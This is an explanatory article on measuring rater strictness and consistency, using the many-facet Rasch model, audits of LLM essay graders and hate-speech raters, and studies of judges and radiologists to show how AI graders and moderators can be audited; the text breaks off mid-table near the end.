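Many AI systems give scores instead of yes-or-no answers. For scores, the many-facet Rasch model, which John Linacre published in 1989, is a well-tested way to separate a grader's strictness from how it orders the work. Language examiners use the model to compare the people who mark essays, and it also works for language models. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) notes that frameworks for automated scoring treat the machine as one more rater and call for evidence about its strictness, fairness and agreement with other raters.

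### Essays, graders and marks on one scale

A grader gives each essay one of several ordered marks. The model predicts the odds that the grader gives mark k instead of the mark just below it:

log(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θ − δ − λ − τₖ

Here θ is the quality of the essay, δ the difficulty of the criterion, λ the strictness of the grader and τₖ the difficulty of the step up to mark k. All four are on the same scale, measured in logits. One extra logit multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

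In the Council of Europe's *Reference Supplement to the Manual for Relating Language Examinations* (2009), Thomas Eckes applies the model to a real exam in German as a foreign language. Eighteen trained raters marked 307 essays on a scale with four levels, numbered 2 to 5. The three steps between levels had difficulties of −3.60, −0.10 and 3.70. The raters' λ values ranged from −2.24 for the most lenient to 2.40 for the strictest, with an average of 0.

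Suppose an essay has a quality of 2 and the criterion has a difficulty of 0. For an average rater, the log odds of a 5 instead of a 4 are 2 − 3.70 = −1.70, so a 5 is about 0.18 times as likely as a 4. Working through every step in this way gives the chance of each level:

| Rater | λ | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Expected level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest | 2.40 | 2% | 56% | 41% | 1% | 3.4 |
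| Average | 0 | 0% | 9% | 77% | 14% | 4.0 |
| Most lenient | −2.24 | 0% | 0% | 37% | 63% | 4.6 |

The same essay will most likely get a 3, a 4 or a 5, depending on who marks it.

Once the software estimates each rater's λ, it can calculate the score that an average rater would have given. One examinee in the German exam had the two strictest raters and averaged 4.33, which rounds to level 4. The corrected score was 4.84, which rounds to level 5. Across the exam, the correction would have changed the level of 53 examinees, or about one in six. *Measuring the Impact of Judge Severity* argues that correcting scores this way is fairer and more practical than retraining judges, because training does not easily change how they see a performance.

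The subtraction has to happen in logits because a strict rater doesn't lower every essay's mark by the same amount. The strictest and most lenient raters differ by 1.2 levels on average at a quality of 2, but by only about 0.5 at a quality of 6, because the lenient rater can't give a mark above 5.

The analysis must also distinguish a strict rater from one who happened to get weak essays. According to *Rating, Judges and Fairness*, an exam can either link its judges through shared work or assign the work at random. In the German exam, two raters marked each essay, and one extra rater marked two of the essays marked by each of the other 17 raters.

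### Graders who don't fit the common ordering

The model predicts an expected score e for every essay and grader, and a variance w around it. Two statistics compare these predictions with the scores x that the grader actually gave:

outfit = average of (x − e)² / w

infit = sum of (x − e)² / sum of w

Infit and outfit are both close to 1 if the grader is about as erratic as the model predicts. In the example above, an average rater has an e of 4.05 and a w of 0.23. Giving the essay a 4 adds almost nothing to the outfit average, while a 3 adds 4.7 and a 2 adds 18. A single very unexpected score can therefore produce a high outfit, whereas a high infit usually requires many moderately unexpected ones. Linacre, in *What do Infit and Outfit, Mean-square and Standardized mean?*, treats values from 0.5 to 1.5 as useful for measurement. Some researchers prefer a narrower range of about 0.7 to 1.3.

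An infit well above 1 means that the grader's scores don't follow the ordering that the other graders' scores support. A grader can be very strict without this problem. The strictest rater in the German exam had an infit of 0.93, while Rater 18, whose strictness was almost exactly average (λ = −0.17), had an infit of 1.30. Correcting for strictness would barely change Rater 18's scores, although they were less predictable than the strictest rater's.

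Subtracting a constant corrects for strictness because strictness shifts every score by the same number of logits. Subtraction can't correct misfit, which raises some scores and lowers others. If a grader overrates long essays and underrates short ones, subtracting a constant leaves the gap between the two groups unchanged. Having the grader score some essays more than once would show whether a high infit comes from random error or from the grader's own consistent ranking.

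Values far below 1 mean the scores are too predictable. The grader may be avoiding the extreme marks, copying a colleague or scoring every criterion from one overall impression.

The basic model assumes that all graders are equally consistent, which *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) notes may be unrealistic. Generalized versions relax this assumption. Patz (2002) describes an alternative, the hierarchical rater model, which estimates each grader's strictness and consistency separately.

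### An audit of twelve AI essay graders

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) is the most thorough audit of this kind so far. Sunkavalli fixed his hypotheses and analysis rules before collecting the data. Twelve language models from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen graded 977 Portuguese practice essays for the ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam. Essays are scored out of 1,000, with up to 200 points for each of five criteria. Every model graded every essay three times. Eleven of the models also graded 1,400 English essays that two trained humans had already scored.

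Researchers call this a crossed design with replications. Human raters rarely have time for it, but here the whole study cost about $460. Since all the models graded the same essays, an auditor can read their relative strictness directly from their average scores. Half of the models are shown here:

| Grader | Average difference from the human score | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---|---|
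| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | 0.50 |
| Nova 2 Lite | −23 | 0.50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −40 | 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | 0.56 |
| Nova Lite | −148 | 0.47 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | 0.53 |

The most lenient and the strictest of the twelve AI graders were 219 points apart, and only one was more lenient than the humans. Yet all twelve had correlations with the human scores between 0.47 and 0.56. Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the same correlation but differed by 149 points on the average essay, so a developer who chose between them by correlation would miss the difference in strictness.

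Sunkavalli then used generalizability analysis, which splits the variance in scores among its possible sources. Because each model graded each essay three times, he could separate stable disagreement from random error. This was not possible with the 1979 survey of federal judges.

| Source of variance | Share of the total |
|---|---|
| Differences between essays, including their topics | 60.2% |
| Differences between graders' averages (level noise) | 16.7% |
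| Stable differences in how graders treat particular essays and topics | 15.3% |
| Differences between runs of the same grader (occasion noise) | 7.8% |

Level noise makes up about 42% of the variance that doesn't come from the essays, close to its 39% share among the federal judges. Strictness is therefore the largest single source of disagreement, but putting every grader on the same average would still leave more than half of it. (The exact shares depend on the choice of essays, which Sunkavalli spread across the range of human scores.)

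Running a grader three times and averaging the results would cut the last row to about 2.6% and leave the other rows unchanged. Nine of the twelve graders reached a reliability of 0.80 with a single run, and the other three needed two. Much of the variation between runs came from the temperature setting of 0.7. Lowering it to 0 made scores more repeatable but changed no grader's average by more than 9 points.

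### Comparing the graders with trained humans

On the English essays, the average scores of the two trained humans differed by at most 1% of the scale. The gap between the highest and lowest averages among the eleven AI graders was 15% to 33% of the scale, depending on the set of essays. Because the gap between extremes tends to be larger with eleven graders than with two, Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations. By that measure, the AI graders' strictness still varied 8 to 15 times as much as the humans'.

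That ratio probably reflects these two humans as much as it reflects AI. The 18 trained raters of the German exam differed far more from one another. After correction for which essays each rater graded, their averages ranged from 3.00 to 4.23, a spread of 41% of the length of the 2-to-5 scale. That four-level scale isn't directly comparable with the ones Sunkavalli used, but training clearly doesn't guarantee that human graders will be equally strict.

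Sunkavalli also tested how much a correction for strictness helps. He compared each AI grader with the human scores on a sample of Portuguese essays, subtracted the average difference and checked the result on other essays. Without correction, the typical error was 191 points. A correction based on ten sample essays reduced it to 167, and one based on a hundred reduced it to 160. Most of the error remained because the graders also disagreed with the humans about which essays were better. Some of that disagreement may be the humans' fault, since the scores came from online marking services and the data don't identify the markers.

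The correction matters much more near a pass mark. With a pass mark of 600, Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all essays and wrongly passed 1%. After correction with a hundred sample essays, it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%. It was no longer far too strict, but it still got about a quarter of the essays wrong.

A constant correction also fails if a grader is lenient with weak essays and strict with strong ones. The AI graders seemed to do this in Portuguese, scoring the weakest fifth of essays 62 points above the humans on average and the strongest fifth 216 points below. Part of this pattern is an illusion, because the essays with the lowest human scores include some that the humans happened to underrate, and almost any other grader will score those higher. Sunkavalli avoided this problem in English by using one human's scores to sort the essays and the other's to measure the AI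 graders' errors. The pattern held on two of the four English sets, disappeared on one and reversed on the last, so an auditor has to check for it on each new task.

### Halo effects and new versions

Graders who score an essay on several criteria may let one overall impression affect every score, which is called the halo effect. To measure it, Sunkavalli used the Rasch model to remove the effects of essay quality and grader strictness, then checked whether the leftover errors on different criteria were correlated. The average correlation was 0.26 for the AI graders on the Portuguese essays and 0.15 for trained humans on English ones, which suggests that AI graders have a stronger halo effect.

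The comparison reversed when the AI graders and the humans scored the same English essays on the same criteria. The AI graders' median halo was 0.19 on one set of essays, against 0.36 and 0.47 for the two humans, and 0.37 on the other set, against 0.53 and 0.59. The humans' figures had risen sharply simply because the new analysis included the AI graders, so halo figures from different studies aren't comparable. Sunkavalli ran this second check only after seeing the first result, and he treats the question as open.

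When six of the cheaper models scored each criterion in a separate request, their median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16. Halo may also explain why the Rasch model fitted these graders badly, with infit values from 0.11 to 0.78. The five scores in one answer were more alike than the Rasch model predicts, so Sunkavalli checked his conclusions about strictness against the raw averages.

New versions of a model often graded quite differently from the old ones:

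| Change of version | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

All five changes were larger than chance would explain. At a school that moved from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6, students' scores would have dropped by 133 points even if the students wrote as well as before. Sunkavalli had predicted that strictness would change while agreement with humans stayed the same, but agreement also changed in four of the five cases. Having both versions grade the same 20 essays would usually reveal every change except the smallest, which takes about 100 essays.

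### Language models rating hate speech

The Rasch model can also show whether a grader is strict in general or only about certain things. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) had nine language models answer ten questions about social media comments, ranging from whether a comment was disrespectful to whether it called for genocide. More than 11,000 people had already answered the same questions, so Sachdeva and Boudol could place the models on a scale built from their answers. They use "severity" to mean reluctance to call a comment hateful, so a model with low severity is strict towards the people who post.

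All nine models flagged comments more readily than the median human. GPT-5.4 was closest to the median, at −0.18 logits, and Llama 3.3 70B was furthest, at −1.27. This gap of 1.09 logits means that, on the same comment and question, Llama's odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring answers were about three times GPT-5.4's. In a wider group of 33 models, the more capable ones tended to flag less readily.

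The models ordered the comments much as people did. When Sachdeva and Boudol built a scale from the models' answers alone, its ranking of 5,990 comments correlated at 0.92 with the human ranking. This is good evidence of a shared ordering, but it compares the nine models as a group with the humans as a group, so a single model could still order the comments differently.

A single strictness figure does not show how a model's strictness varied with the label and with the group a comment was about. The models applied the general label "hate speech" especially readily but were more reluctant than expected to say that a comment dehumanized people or called for violence or genocide. For one comment about violence against disabled people, about 88% of both humans and models called it violent, but 75% of the humans and only 11% of the models called it genocidal. All nine models flagged comments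 about Muslims more readily than their overall strictness predicted, and they generally flagged comments about gay people less readily than predicted.

The order of the questions also affected the models' answers. Four of the models were significantly less likely to choose the more hateful answers when the question about genocide came first and the one about general sentiment came last. For GPT-OSS 120B, the odds of choosing those answers fell by almost half.

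The models' step difficulties were also out of order on the questions about dehumanization, violence and genocide. It should be harder to get from "agree" to "strongly agree", for example, than from "neutral" to "agree". When two neighbouring steps are reversed, the answer between them is never the most likely one, so the scale has fewer working answers than it appears to. The models still agreed well with each other about violence (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.76), so a check of agreement alone would have missed the fault. An auditor can often fix it by merging neighbouring answers.

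### Difficulty left over after the scores align

Even after a correction for strictness, AI graders may make mistakes on different cases from humans. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, tested this with 1,600 summaries of news articles. Eight people and 17 small open models had rated each summary for coherence, factual consistency, fluency and relevance. Cong and colleagues fitted one Rasch model to the human ratings and another to the AI ratings. For each summary and criterion, they then measured how far each group's ratings were, on average, from its Rasch model's predictions, which they call residual hardness.

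The two groups' estimates had a rank correlation of 0.37 for summary quality but only 0.09 for residual hardness. Restricting the comparison to the better graders, the three human experts and the seven largest AI models, raised the correlation for quality to 0.69 but left the one for hardness at 0.09.

The difference was clearest for factual consistency, which requires checking a summary against its source. Cong and colleagues called a case hard if its residual hardness was above the group's median across all criteria. By that standard, 75% of the consistency cases were hard for the AI models and 51% for the humans. The pattern was reversed when judging whether a summary was well organized, with 35% of cases hard for the models and 57% for the humans.

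The figure of 0.09 probably understates the overlap, because each hardness value averages only a few ratings and is therefore noisy. The models were also small, with at most 14 billion parameters. Still, the results are a reason not to send human reviewers only the cases that people find difficult, since some cases that people find easy may be the ones where an AI grader most needs checking. Cong and colleagues tried to predict those cases from features such as length and the number of digits. Their method ranked such a case above another one 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

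### Strict compared with whom

The Rasch model usually measures strictness relative to the panel's average, so a grader can look lenient because the others are harsh. Sunkavalli's twelve graders scored the Portuguese essays 88 points below the humans on average. Amazon's Nova Pro scored them 63 points below the humans, so it was strict compared with the humans but 25 points more lenient than the average AI grader. Changing the reference point doesn't affect the 219-point spread.

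Agreement within a panel doesn't solve this problem. Raters 13 and 16 in the German exam gave the same level to 60% of the essays they both rated, one of the highest rates in the exam. They were also the two strictest raters, and an auditor who saw only their scores would have had no reason to suspect that either was unusually strict.

Rater 13 looked far less reliable when compared with the much more lenient Rater 03. They agreed on only 5 of the 21 essays they both rated, and Rater 03 gave the higher level on the other 16.

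Strictness may not carry over to another task either. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the strictest grader in Portuguese, but Claude Haiku 4.5 was the strictest in English. Rewording the instructions changed the order of strictness considerably in English but only a little in Portuguese. On the Portuguese essays, asking for one overall score instead of five separate ones made some graders noticeably stricter and others more lenient.

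The most basic assumption is that the graders broadly share one ordering of quality. Eckes reports that experienced language examiners fall into types, with some caring most about vocabulary and grammar and others about fluency. If a panel contains two such groups, the model will place the essays in a compromise order that neither group agrees with. The smaller group will tend to appear to misfit, even if its view of good writing is closer to what the exam is supposed to measure.

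## When each case is decided only once

Most real records, such as those of courts and content platforms, hold only one decision per case, so the auditor never sees what other deciders would have done. With an AI system, the auditor can often run old cases again to get more decisions. But the company may have retired the model version or deleted the posts, or an agent's choice may have depended on a live website that has since changed. The auditor then has only the log. Researchers who study courts and hospitals have worked with such records for years, using response rates alone, second reviews of some cases, or later outcomes.

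### What random assignment adds

If a court assigns cases to judges at random, each judge gets a similar mix of cases. If one judge then grants 40% of claims and another grants 20%, the part of the gap that isn't due to chance comes from the judges. Without random assignment, it could come from the cases. For example, a moderator on the night shift may remove more posts because worse posts arrive at night, and a router that sends the riskiest requests to the largest model will make that model look strict.

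Assignment is rarely random across a whole organisation. The US Patent Office first sorts applications by technology and sends each one to a group of specialist examiners. Only the choice of examiner within the group is close to random. *Leniency Designs* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár, 2025), a guide to research that uses differences in leniency between examiners, therefore compares each examiner with the colleagues who could have received the same application. An auditor whose router sorts requests by language or topic should likewise compare models within each language or topic.

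The auditor can partly check whether cases were assigned at random. If they were, facts fixed before assignment, such as the length of a post or the user's country, shouldn't predict who decided the case. Norris ran this check on the Canadian refugee judges, who take turns on duty and receive whatever files have piled up. The claimants' gender and region of origin had no significant relation to how often their judge approved claims.

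Leaving out unfinished cases can bias a measure of strictness. In the New York asylum records that Fischman studied, applicants were more likely to abandon or withdraw a claim if they were assigned a strict judge. Excluding those claims would have made the strict judges look more lenient than they were, so Fischman counted the claims as denials. The same problem arises when a user gives up halfway through a conversation with a cautious AI model.

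Random assignment identifies differences in strictness but doesn't show which cases two deciders would have treated differently. Matching similar cases doesn't fully solve this problem. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines more than 22,000 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. On matched cases, the same magistrate reached the same result 76% of the time, while different magistrates agreed only about 55% of the time. The gap suggests that the outcome depends on the magistrate, but differences in either strictness or how magistrates order cases could produce it. The agreement rates themselves are also hard to interpret. Magistrates granted release on a personal bond in only 17.5% of all the cases, so two magistrates who did this at random would agree about 71% of the time. Different magistrates agreed less often than that on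 the matched cases, so those cases were probably not typical.

Cases that look the same in a dataset can also differ in court. For each magistrate, Manchanda and colleagues looked for decisions that no good simple rule could reproduce. These made up between 2% and 33% of cases, depending on the magistrate. When they checked a sample against the hearing records, every sampled decision involved a data error, a charge in another county or a detail missing from the dataset, so an auditor with only the dataset might have blamed the magistrates.

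### Bounds from response rates

Fischman shows how much disagreement two response rates allow. If two deciders say yes to shares p and q of the same kind of cases, then

|p − q| ≤ disagreement ≤ min(p + q, 2 − p − q)

To see why, let x be the share of cases to which both would say yes. They disagree on the cases where only one would say yes, a share of p + q − 2x. x can't be larger than the smaller of p and q, which gives the lower bound. It also can't be less than zero, or less than p + q − 1, because the two sets of yes decisions must overlap by at least that much when p + q is more than 1. Those two limits give the upper bound.

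Fischman tests the bounds on two US Supreme Court justices. In the 2000 to 2009 terms, Clarence Thomas voted in the liberal direction 29% of the time and Ruth Bader Ginsburg 62% of the time. From these rates alone, they could have disagreed on anything from 33% to 91% of cases. Supreme Court justices vote on the same cases, so the true figure is available:

| | Thomas liberal | Thomas conservative |
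|---|---|---|
| **Ginsburg liberal** | 25% | 37% |
| **Ginsburg conservative** | 4% | 34% |

Ginsburg and Thomas disagreed on 41% of cases. If Ginsburg had voted liberal whenever Thomas did, and each justice's overall share of liberal votes had stayed the same, they would have disagreed on 33%. Thomas was the more liberal of the two in 4% of cases, which adds twice that share, or 8 points.

Fischman calls two judges monotonic if one says yes to every case the other says yes to, and perhaps to more. Judges who rank cases in the same order, each apply a fixed threshold and make no random errors always fit this pattern, and the lower bound on their total disagreement is then exact. Two settings of one AI model can come close. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) describes four models that labelled items safe or unsafe under a strict rubric and then under a lenient one. Between 32%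 and 71% of the labels changed, depending on the model, and at least 99% of the changes went from unsafe to safe. The difference between the two response rates is a good estimate of total disagreement for such a pair of settings, but it may not be for different models or different people.

With many deciders, the auditor can average over all pairs of deciders. Fischman examined 2,593 asylum claims by Chinese applicants in New York in 2003. Among judges with at least 50 of these claims, one granted 89% and another granted 2%. Two randomly chosen judges would have disagreed on between 29% and 52% of the claims if both had decided them.

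Splitting the cases by type can narrow the bounds but never widen them. If two moderators each remove 30% of posts from a queue that is half spam and half insults, they could disagree on anywhere from 0% to 60% of posts, based on those totals alone. But if one removes 50% of the spam and 10% of the insults, and the other does the reverse, they must disagree on at least 40% of each type.

Small samples inflate the lower bound on disagreement. If two moderators each remove 20% of posts in the long run, their observed removal rates will differ by about 4.5 percentage points on average when each has handled only 100 posts. Without a correction, that gap would imply some disagreement even if they always agreed. Fischman corrects for this by redrawing the data many times and estimating how far the bound overshoots.

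A company that splits live traffic at random between two versions of a model can use the same formula. If one version refuses 6% of requests and the other 9%, they would disagree on between 3% and 15% of requests. The auditor should count only each user's first attempt, because people often retry after a refusal, and the retries would add refusals. The bounds won't usually show whether an update made the system more coherent, because the ranges before and after will overlap. If the company can run both versions on the same requests, even for a day, counting the disagreements directly is much better.

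### Open questions or mistakes

If judges decide the same kind of case differently, either some of them are wrong or the law leaves some cases open. We can't tell from response rates how common errors and open cases are, but Fischman shows that the rates rule out some combinations of the two. His example is a court of seven judges with equal caseloads, who say yes to 10%, 20%, 25%, 30%, 35%, 50% and 60% of cases.

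Suppose first that every case has one right answer, and that the right answer is yes in 30% of cases. The judge who says yes to 10% must be wrong in at least 20% of cases, and the judge who says yes to 60% must be wrong in at least 30%. Averaged over all seven judges, the minimum error rate is 12.9%. Any other correct rate would give a higher minimum, because 30% is the median of the judges' seven rates and the median has the smallest total distance to them.

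Suppose the law leaves 20% of cases open. A judge can say yes to all, some or none of them without making a mistake, so a perfect judge's response rate can fall anywhere in a band 20 points wide. If the band runs from 20% to 40%, only three judges fall outside it, and the minimum error rate drops to 5.7%. For nobody to be wrong, the band has to stretch from 10% to 60%, so at least half of all cases must be open.

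Fischman calls the plot of the minimum error rate against the share of open cases the indeterminacy-error curve. Points below the curve are impossible, but points on or just above it are consistent with the response rates. For the New York asylum claims, at least 20% of decisions were wrong if every claim had one right answer, and at least 10% were wrong if a fifth of the claims were open. It is possible that no decision was wrong only if at least 84% of the claims were open.

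The curve is useful when people disagree about how clear a rule is. Suppose three models each receive an equal random share of the traffic and remove 4%, 6% and 11% of posts. If the policy team considers its rule clear, it has to accept that the models' average error rate is at least 2.3%. If it considers all three models correct, it has to accept that the rule allows either decision on at least 7% of posts. The real error rate could be far higher in either case.

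### A second reviewer in Canadian refugee appeals

Norris improves on the bounds by studying a court where some cases reach a second judge. People whom Canada's refugee board has turned down can appeal to the Federal Court. One judge reads the papers and decides whether the claimant has an arguable case. If so, the case goes to a full hearing, usually before a different judge. First-round judges approve 14% of claimants and second-round judges approve 44% of those, so about 6% succeed overall.

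As in the model for moderators, a judge approves a claimant if s + v + e > t, but s is now the strength of the case as judges in general would see it. We can't separate the threshold from the errors using approval rates alone, but we can with the second round, because it provides a check on the claimants the first judge approved.

Take 100 claimants, of whom 20 have strong cases and 80 have weak ones. Two first-round judges each approve 14:

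| | Strong cases approved | Weak cases approved | Expected to win in the second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 10 | 4 | 7.8 (56%) |
| Judge 2 | 6 | 8 | 5.8 (41%) |

The last column assumes that second-round judges approve 70% of strong cases and 20% of weak ones. These judges make many mistakes, but the success rates still show that Judge 1 chose better. The method needs only a second reviewer who is more likely to approve a strong case than a weak one. In the Canadian data, the share of a judge's approved claimants who went on to win ranged from 37% for a judge at the 10th percentile to 56% for one at the 90th.

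Norris assesses second-round judges using where their cases came from. One lenient first-round judge approved about 70% of claimants, while no other approved more than 28%. Cases from the stricter judges were stronger on average, so a second-round judge who can recognise strength will approve a noticeably larger share of them. To compare judges with different approval rates, Norris also needs something that moves a judge's threshold without changing how well the judge assesses a case. He uses the timing of decisions, because approval rates changed late in the week and at lunchtime, though leaving timing out gave similar results. He also has to assume particular distributions for case strength and errors.

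The errors were large, with a standard deviation slightly above that of case strength for the median first-round judge. Norris (2018), in *Three Essays in Applied Microeconomics*, estimates that two judges with the same approval rate would disagree on 13.2% of claimants. If two judges each approved 14% of claimants by tossing a weighted coin, they would disagree on 24%, so Norris places the actual judges roughly halfway between perfect consistency and coin flipping. A similarly strict colleague would have rejected 58% of the average judge's approvals.

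The 13.2% figure assumes that judges' errors are independent. If judges tend to misread the same files in the same way, they disagree less, and without the independence assumption the 2017 model's lower bound on disagreement is only 3.6%. Later versions of the work rely less on assumptions. Norris (2018) puts disagreement between similarly strict judges at 10% of cases or more, and a later version puts disagreement at 17% or more of all appeals.

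The 13% and 17% figures measure different things, so the second is not an upward revision of the first. The 13% is a best estimate for judges with equal approval rates, while the 17% is a minimum that seems to include pairs of judges who differ in strictness. It seems to include them because the 17% is 150% higher than the figure from older methods, which puts the older figure at about 7%, and a bound based on response rates would be zero for judges with equal rates. The 2017 model's estimate for all pairs was 23%, which is compatible with a minimum of 17%, just as 13% is compatible with a minimum of 10%.

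A second review can raise the minimum disagreement between moderators A and C above zero, even though they remove posts at the same rate. The flawless appeals desk upholds 150 of A's removals but only 100 of C's. If their posts came from the same random stream, then per 1,000 posts, A must remove at least 50 rule-breaking ones that C would keep, and C must remove at least 50 harmless ones that A would keep, so they disagree on at least 10% of posts.

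Norris also asks whether the errors are random or reflect judges' private views of the law. If some judges shared a view, for example that procedural faults matter most, certain pairs would agree more often than the model predicts. He found no sign of such pairs and concludes that most of the error is random. This evidence is indirect, because the test would miss a view held by only one judge, although Norris considers refugee appeals too simple for every judge to have their own. But when the same judge handled both rounds, the two errors had a correlation of 0.32, which could reflect a stable quirk or the judge's memory of the case.

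Other evidence suggests that the measure reflects real differences in consistency. Refugee lawyers whom Norris surveyed tended to rate judges who scored well on the measure as consistent. Judges also became more consistent with experience. Norris estimates that similarly strict judges would disagree on 74% of approvals if all were in their first year, and on 30% if all had more than ten years' experience.

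### Appeals and human review of AI decisions

The same method works for a platform that randomly assigns each post to one of several AI moderators and has people review some of the removals. The comparison is less fair if the moderators' removal rates differ, because a strict moderator removes more borderline posts, so reviewers will overturn more of its removals even if it judges posts just as well.

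Most appeals systems, however, review the decisions that users choose to appeal, not a random sample. Suppose half of the people whose harmless posts A removed appeal, along with a tenth of those whose posts really broke the rule. The desk sees 40 wrong removals and 15 right ones, so it upholds 27% of the removals it reviews, although 65% of all A's removals were correct. With the same appeal habits, C's figure would be 13%, so C would still look worse. But if C's removal notices hide the appeal link and only a tenth of its users appeal, whether or not their posts broke the rule, the desk will uphold 43% of the C removals it reviews, and C will look much better than A.

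Real courts have this problem too. Fragomen's *New Study Reveals Surprising Data on Certain Immigration Appeals* (2015) reports Stanford research showing that the US immigration appeals process reviews a small and skewed sample of cases. Fischman also warns against treating appeal judges' opinions as independent, since the judges discuss cases and may prefer to agree. In Switzerland, three judges decide each asylum appeal together, but *Inferring Individual Preferences from Group Decisions* finds that in 45% of cases the decision follows the presiding judge's view instead of the majority's. A panel of three reviewers may therefore provide only one independent opinion.

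Reviewers who can see the original decision may simply confirm it. If the appeals desk upheld half of all removals without reading the files, it would uphold 83% of A's removals and 72% of C's overall. The gap between A and C would shrink from 22 points to 11, and both would look better than they are. In the Canadian court, second-round judges know that a colleague found the case arguable, but the colleague gives no written reasons, and judges told Norris that they rarely look up who it was. A platform can go further by hiding both the original decision and who made it.

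The reviewer's errors should also be independent of the first decider's. A model that reviews its own removals, or those of a closely related model, may repeat the misreading and uphold the removal. Reversals can also result from new information. If a user explains on appeal that an apparent threat was a song lyric, a reversal doesn't show that the first decision was careless. Norris has the same difficulty with the second round, where a hearing can reveal facts that weren't in the case papers, so he draws his conclusions mainly from the first round.

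Reviewing only removals misses any mistakes among the posts that stayed up. Norris's data on a very lenient judge illustrate how many successful claims can be missed when some cases go no further. After adjustments for office and timing, that judge approved 67% of claimants, and 27% of those won at the hearing. At least 18% of all claimants would therefore have won if the court had heard everyone, compared with the 6% who did. An auditor can look for missed cases by drawing a random sample of all decisions, including the posts that stayed up, and sending it to reviewers who don't know the original outcomes.

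### Chest X-rays and later outcomes

Later events sometimes show whether a decision was right. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2019), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, started from about 5.5 million chest X-rays taken in the emergency departments of US veterans' hospitals. Each X-ray goes to whichever radiologist is on call, so assignment is close to random at a given hospital and time. Chan and colleagues recorded whether each patient was diagnosed with pneumonia, and counted a miss when an undiagnosed patient came back with pneumonia within ten days.

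Patients diagnosed with pneumonia get antibiotics, and afterwards it is often impossible to tell whether they had it. False alarms are therefore hidden, but misses are visible, and they are enough to test whether the radiologists share an ordering.

If two radiologists rank patients identically and one has a lower threshold, that radiologist diagnoses everyone the other would, plus some more. Each extra patient is either sick, which removes one miss, or healthy, which changes nothing. So for radiologists 1 and 2,

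−1 ≤ (miss rate₂ − miss rate₁) / (diagnosis rate₂ − diagnosis rate₁) ≤ 0

For example, suppose one radiologist would diagnose 90 of 1,000 patients and miss 8, while another would diagnose 120 and miss 14. If the second diagnosed the same 90 people plus 30 more, the second would miss at most 8. So at least 6 of the 14 must be patients the first would have caught.

Chan and colleagues found this pattern across the hospitals. Radiologists who diagnosed pneumonia more often also missed it more often. Moving a patient from a radiologist at the 10th percentile of diagnosis rates to one at the 90th raised the chance of a diagnosis from 8.9% to 12.3%. Among radiologists with the same diagnosis rate, miss rates still differed by 0.7 percentage points between the 10th and 90th percentiles.

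Differences between radiologists' patients can't explain the positive relationship. In the full data, radiologists with high diagnosis rates got slightly sicker patients, but the relationship was even stronger in the 44 of 104 hospital systems where patients' ages were balanced across radiologists. Other traits turned out to be balanced in those systems too. Some patients must also have developed pneumonia after the X-ray, when nobody could have caught it, but this can't explain the result either, because a radiologist who diagnoses more people leaves fewer undiagnosed patients to fall ill later.

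To measure how much skill matters, Chan and colleagues fitted a signal detection model in which each radiologist has their own threshold and accuracy. The radiologist's reading had an average correlation of 0.85 with the patient's true condition, ranging from 0.76 at the 10th percentile to 0.93 at the 90th. Giving every radiologist the same accuracy would reduce the variation in diagnosis rates by 39% and in miss rates by 78%. Giving them all the same view of how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm would reduce the variation in diagnosis rates by 29% and hardly change the variation in miss rates. These percentages depend on the model's use of bell curves, but the positive relationship between diagnosis rates and miss rates does not.

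An auditor who saw only the diagnosis rates would probably have called the high diagnosers strict and asked them to diagnose less often. They had lower thresholds, which can be sensible for a less accurate reader when misses are harmful, but their larger problem was low accuracy.

### When a common ordering fails

Economists who use judges as natural experiments usually assume monotonicity, which here means that strict judges imprison everyone lenient judges would, plus some others. To measure how prison affects people, for instance, they compare defendants who happened to get strict judges with those who got lenient ones. If monotonicity holds, any difference in later outcomes comes from the extra people imprisoned.

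The X-ray results show what can happen when the assumption fails. The readers who diagnosed pneumonia more often were also less accurate, so more of their patients returned with it. If we relied on the assumption anyway, the data would imply that diagnosing patients with pneumonia, and so giving them antibiotics, makes them more likely to return with it.

Strict monotonicity probably fails in most courts. BI Norwegian Business School describes a study of judicial panels that covers more than 2,900 cases in five settings, including the US Supreme Court and appeal courts in Norway and São Paulo. In up to half of the cases where judges disagreed, the usually more lenient judge was the harsher one. *Judging Judge Fixed Effects* (Frandsen, Lefgren and Leslie, 2023) proposes a weaker condition under which the method still works. The panels roughly met a condition of this kind because the violations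 mostly cancelled out. Norris likewise found that inconsistency among the Canadian judges would bias a typical estimate by only about 5%.

The violations didn't cancel out among radiologists, because accuracy was correlated with the diagnosis rate. If the mix of accurate and inaccurate radiologists had been the same at every diagnosis rate, misses would still have fallen on average as diagnoses rose. An auditor therefore can't assume that departures from a common ordering are harmless just because they were harmless in one court.

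The usual check for monotonicity would not have caught the problem. It tests whether each group of patients, such as older ones or those with a fever, is more likely to get a diagnosis from a radiologist who diagnoses more overall. The X-ray data passed this check, but the radiologists differed in how well they recognised sick patients within each group, which only the later outcomes revealed.

A slope between −1 and 0 doesn't prove a shared ordering either. Two moderators with the same accuracy but independent random errors can have the same removal and miss rates yet disagree on many posts.

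For an AI system, the equivalent data come from versions that handle random shares of the traffic, with a follow-up of what each one let through. Three versions of a moderation model might have these records:

| Version | Posts removed | Posts left up and later confirmed to break the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0% | 0.9% |
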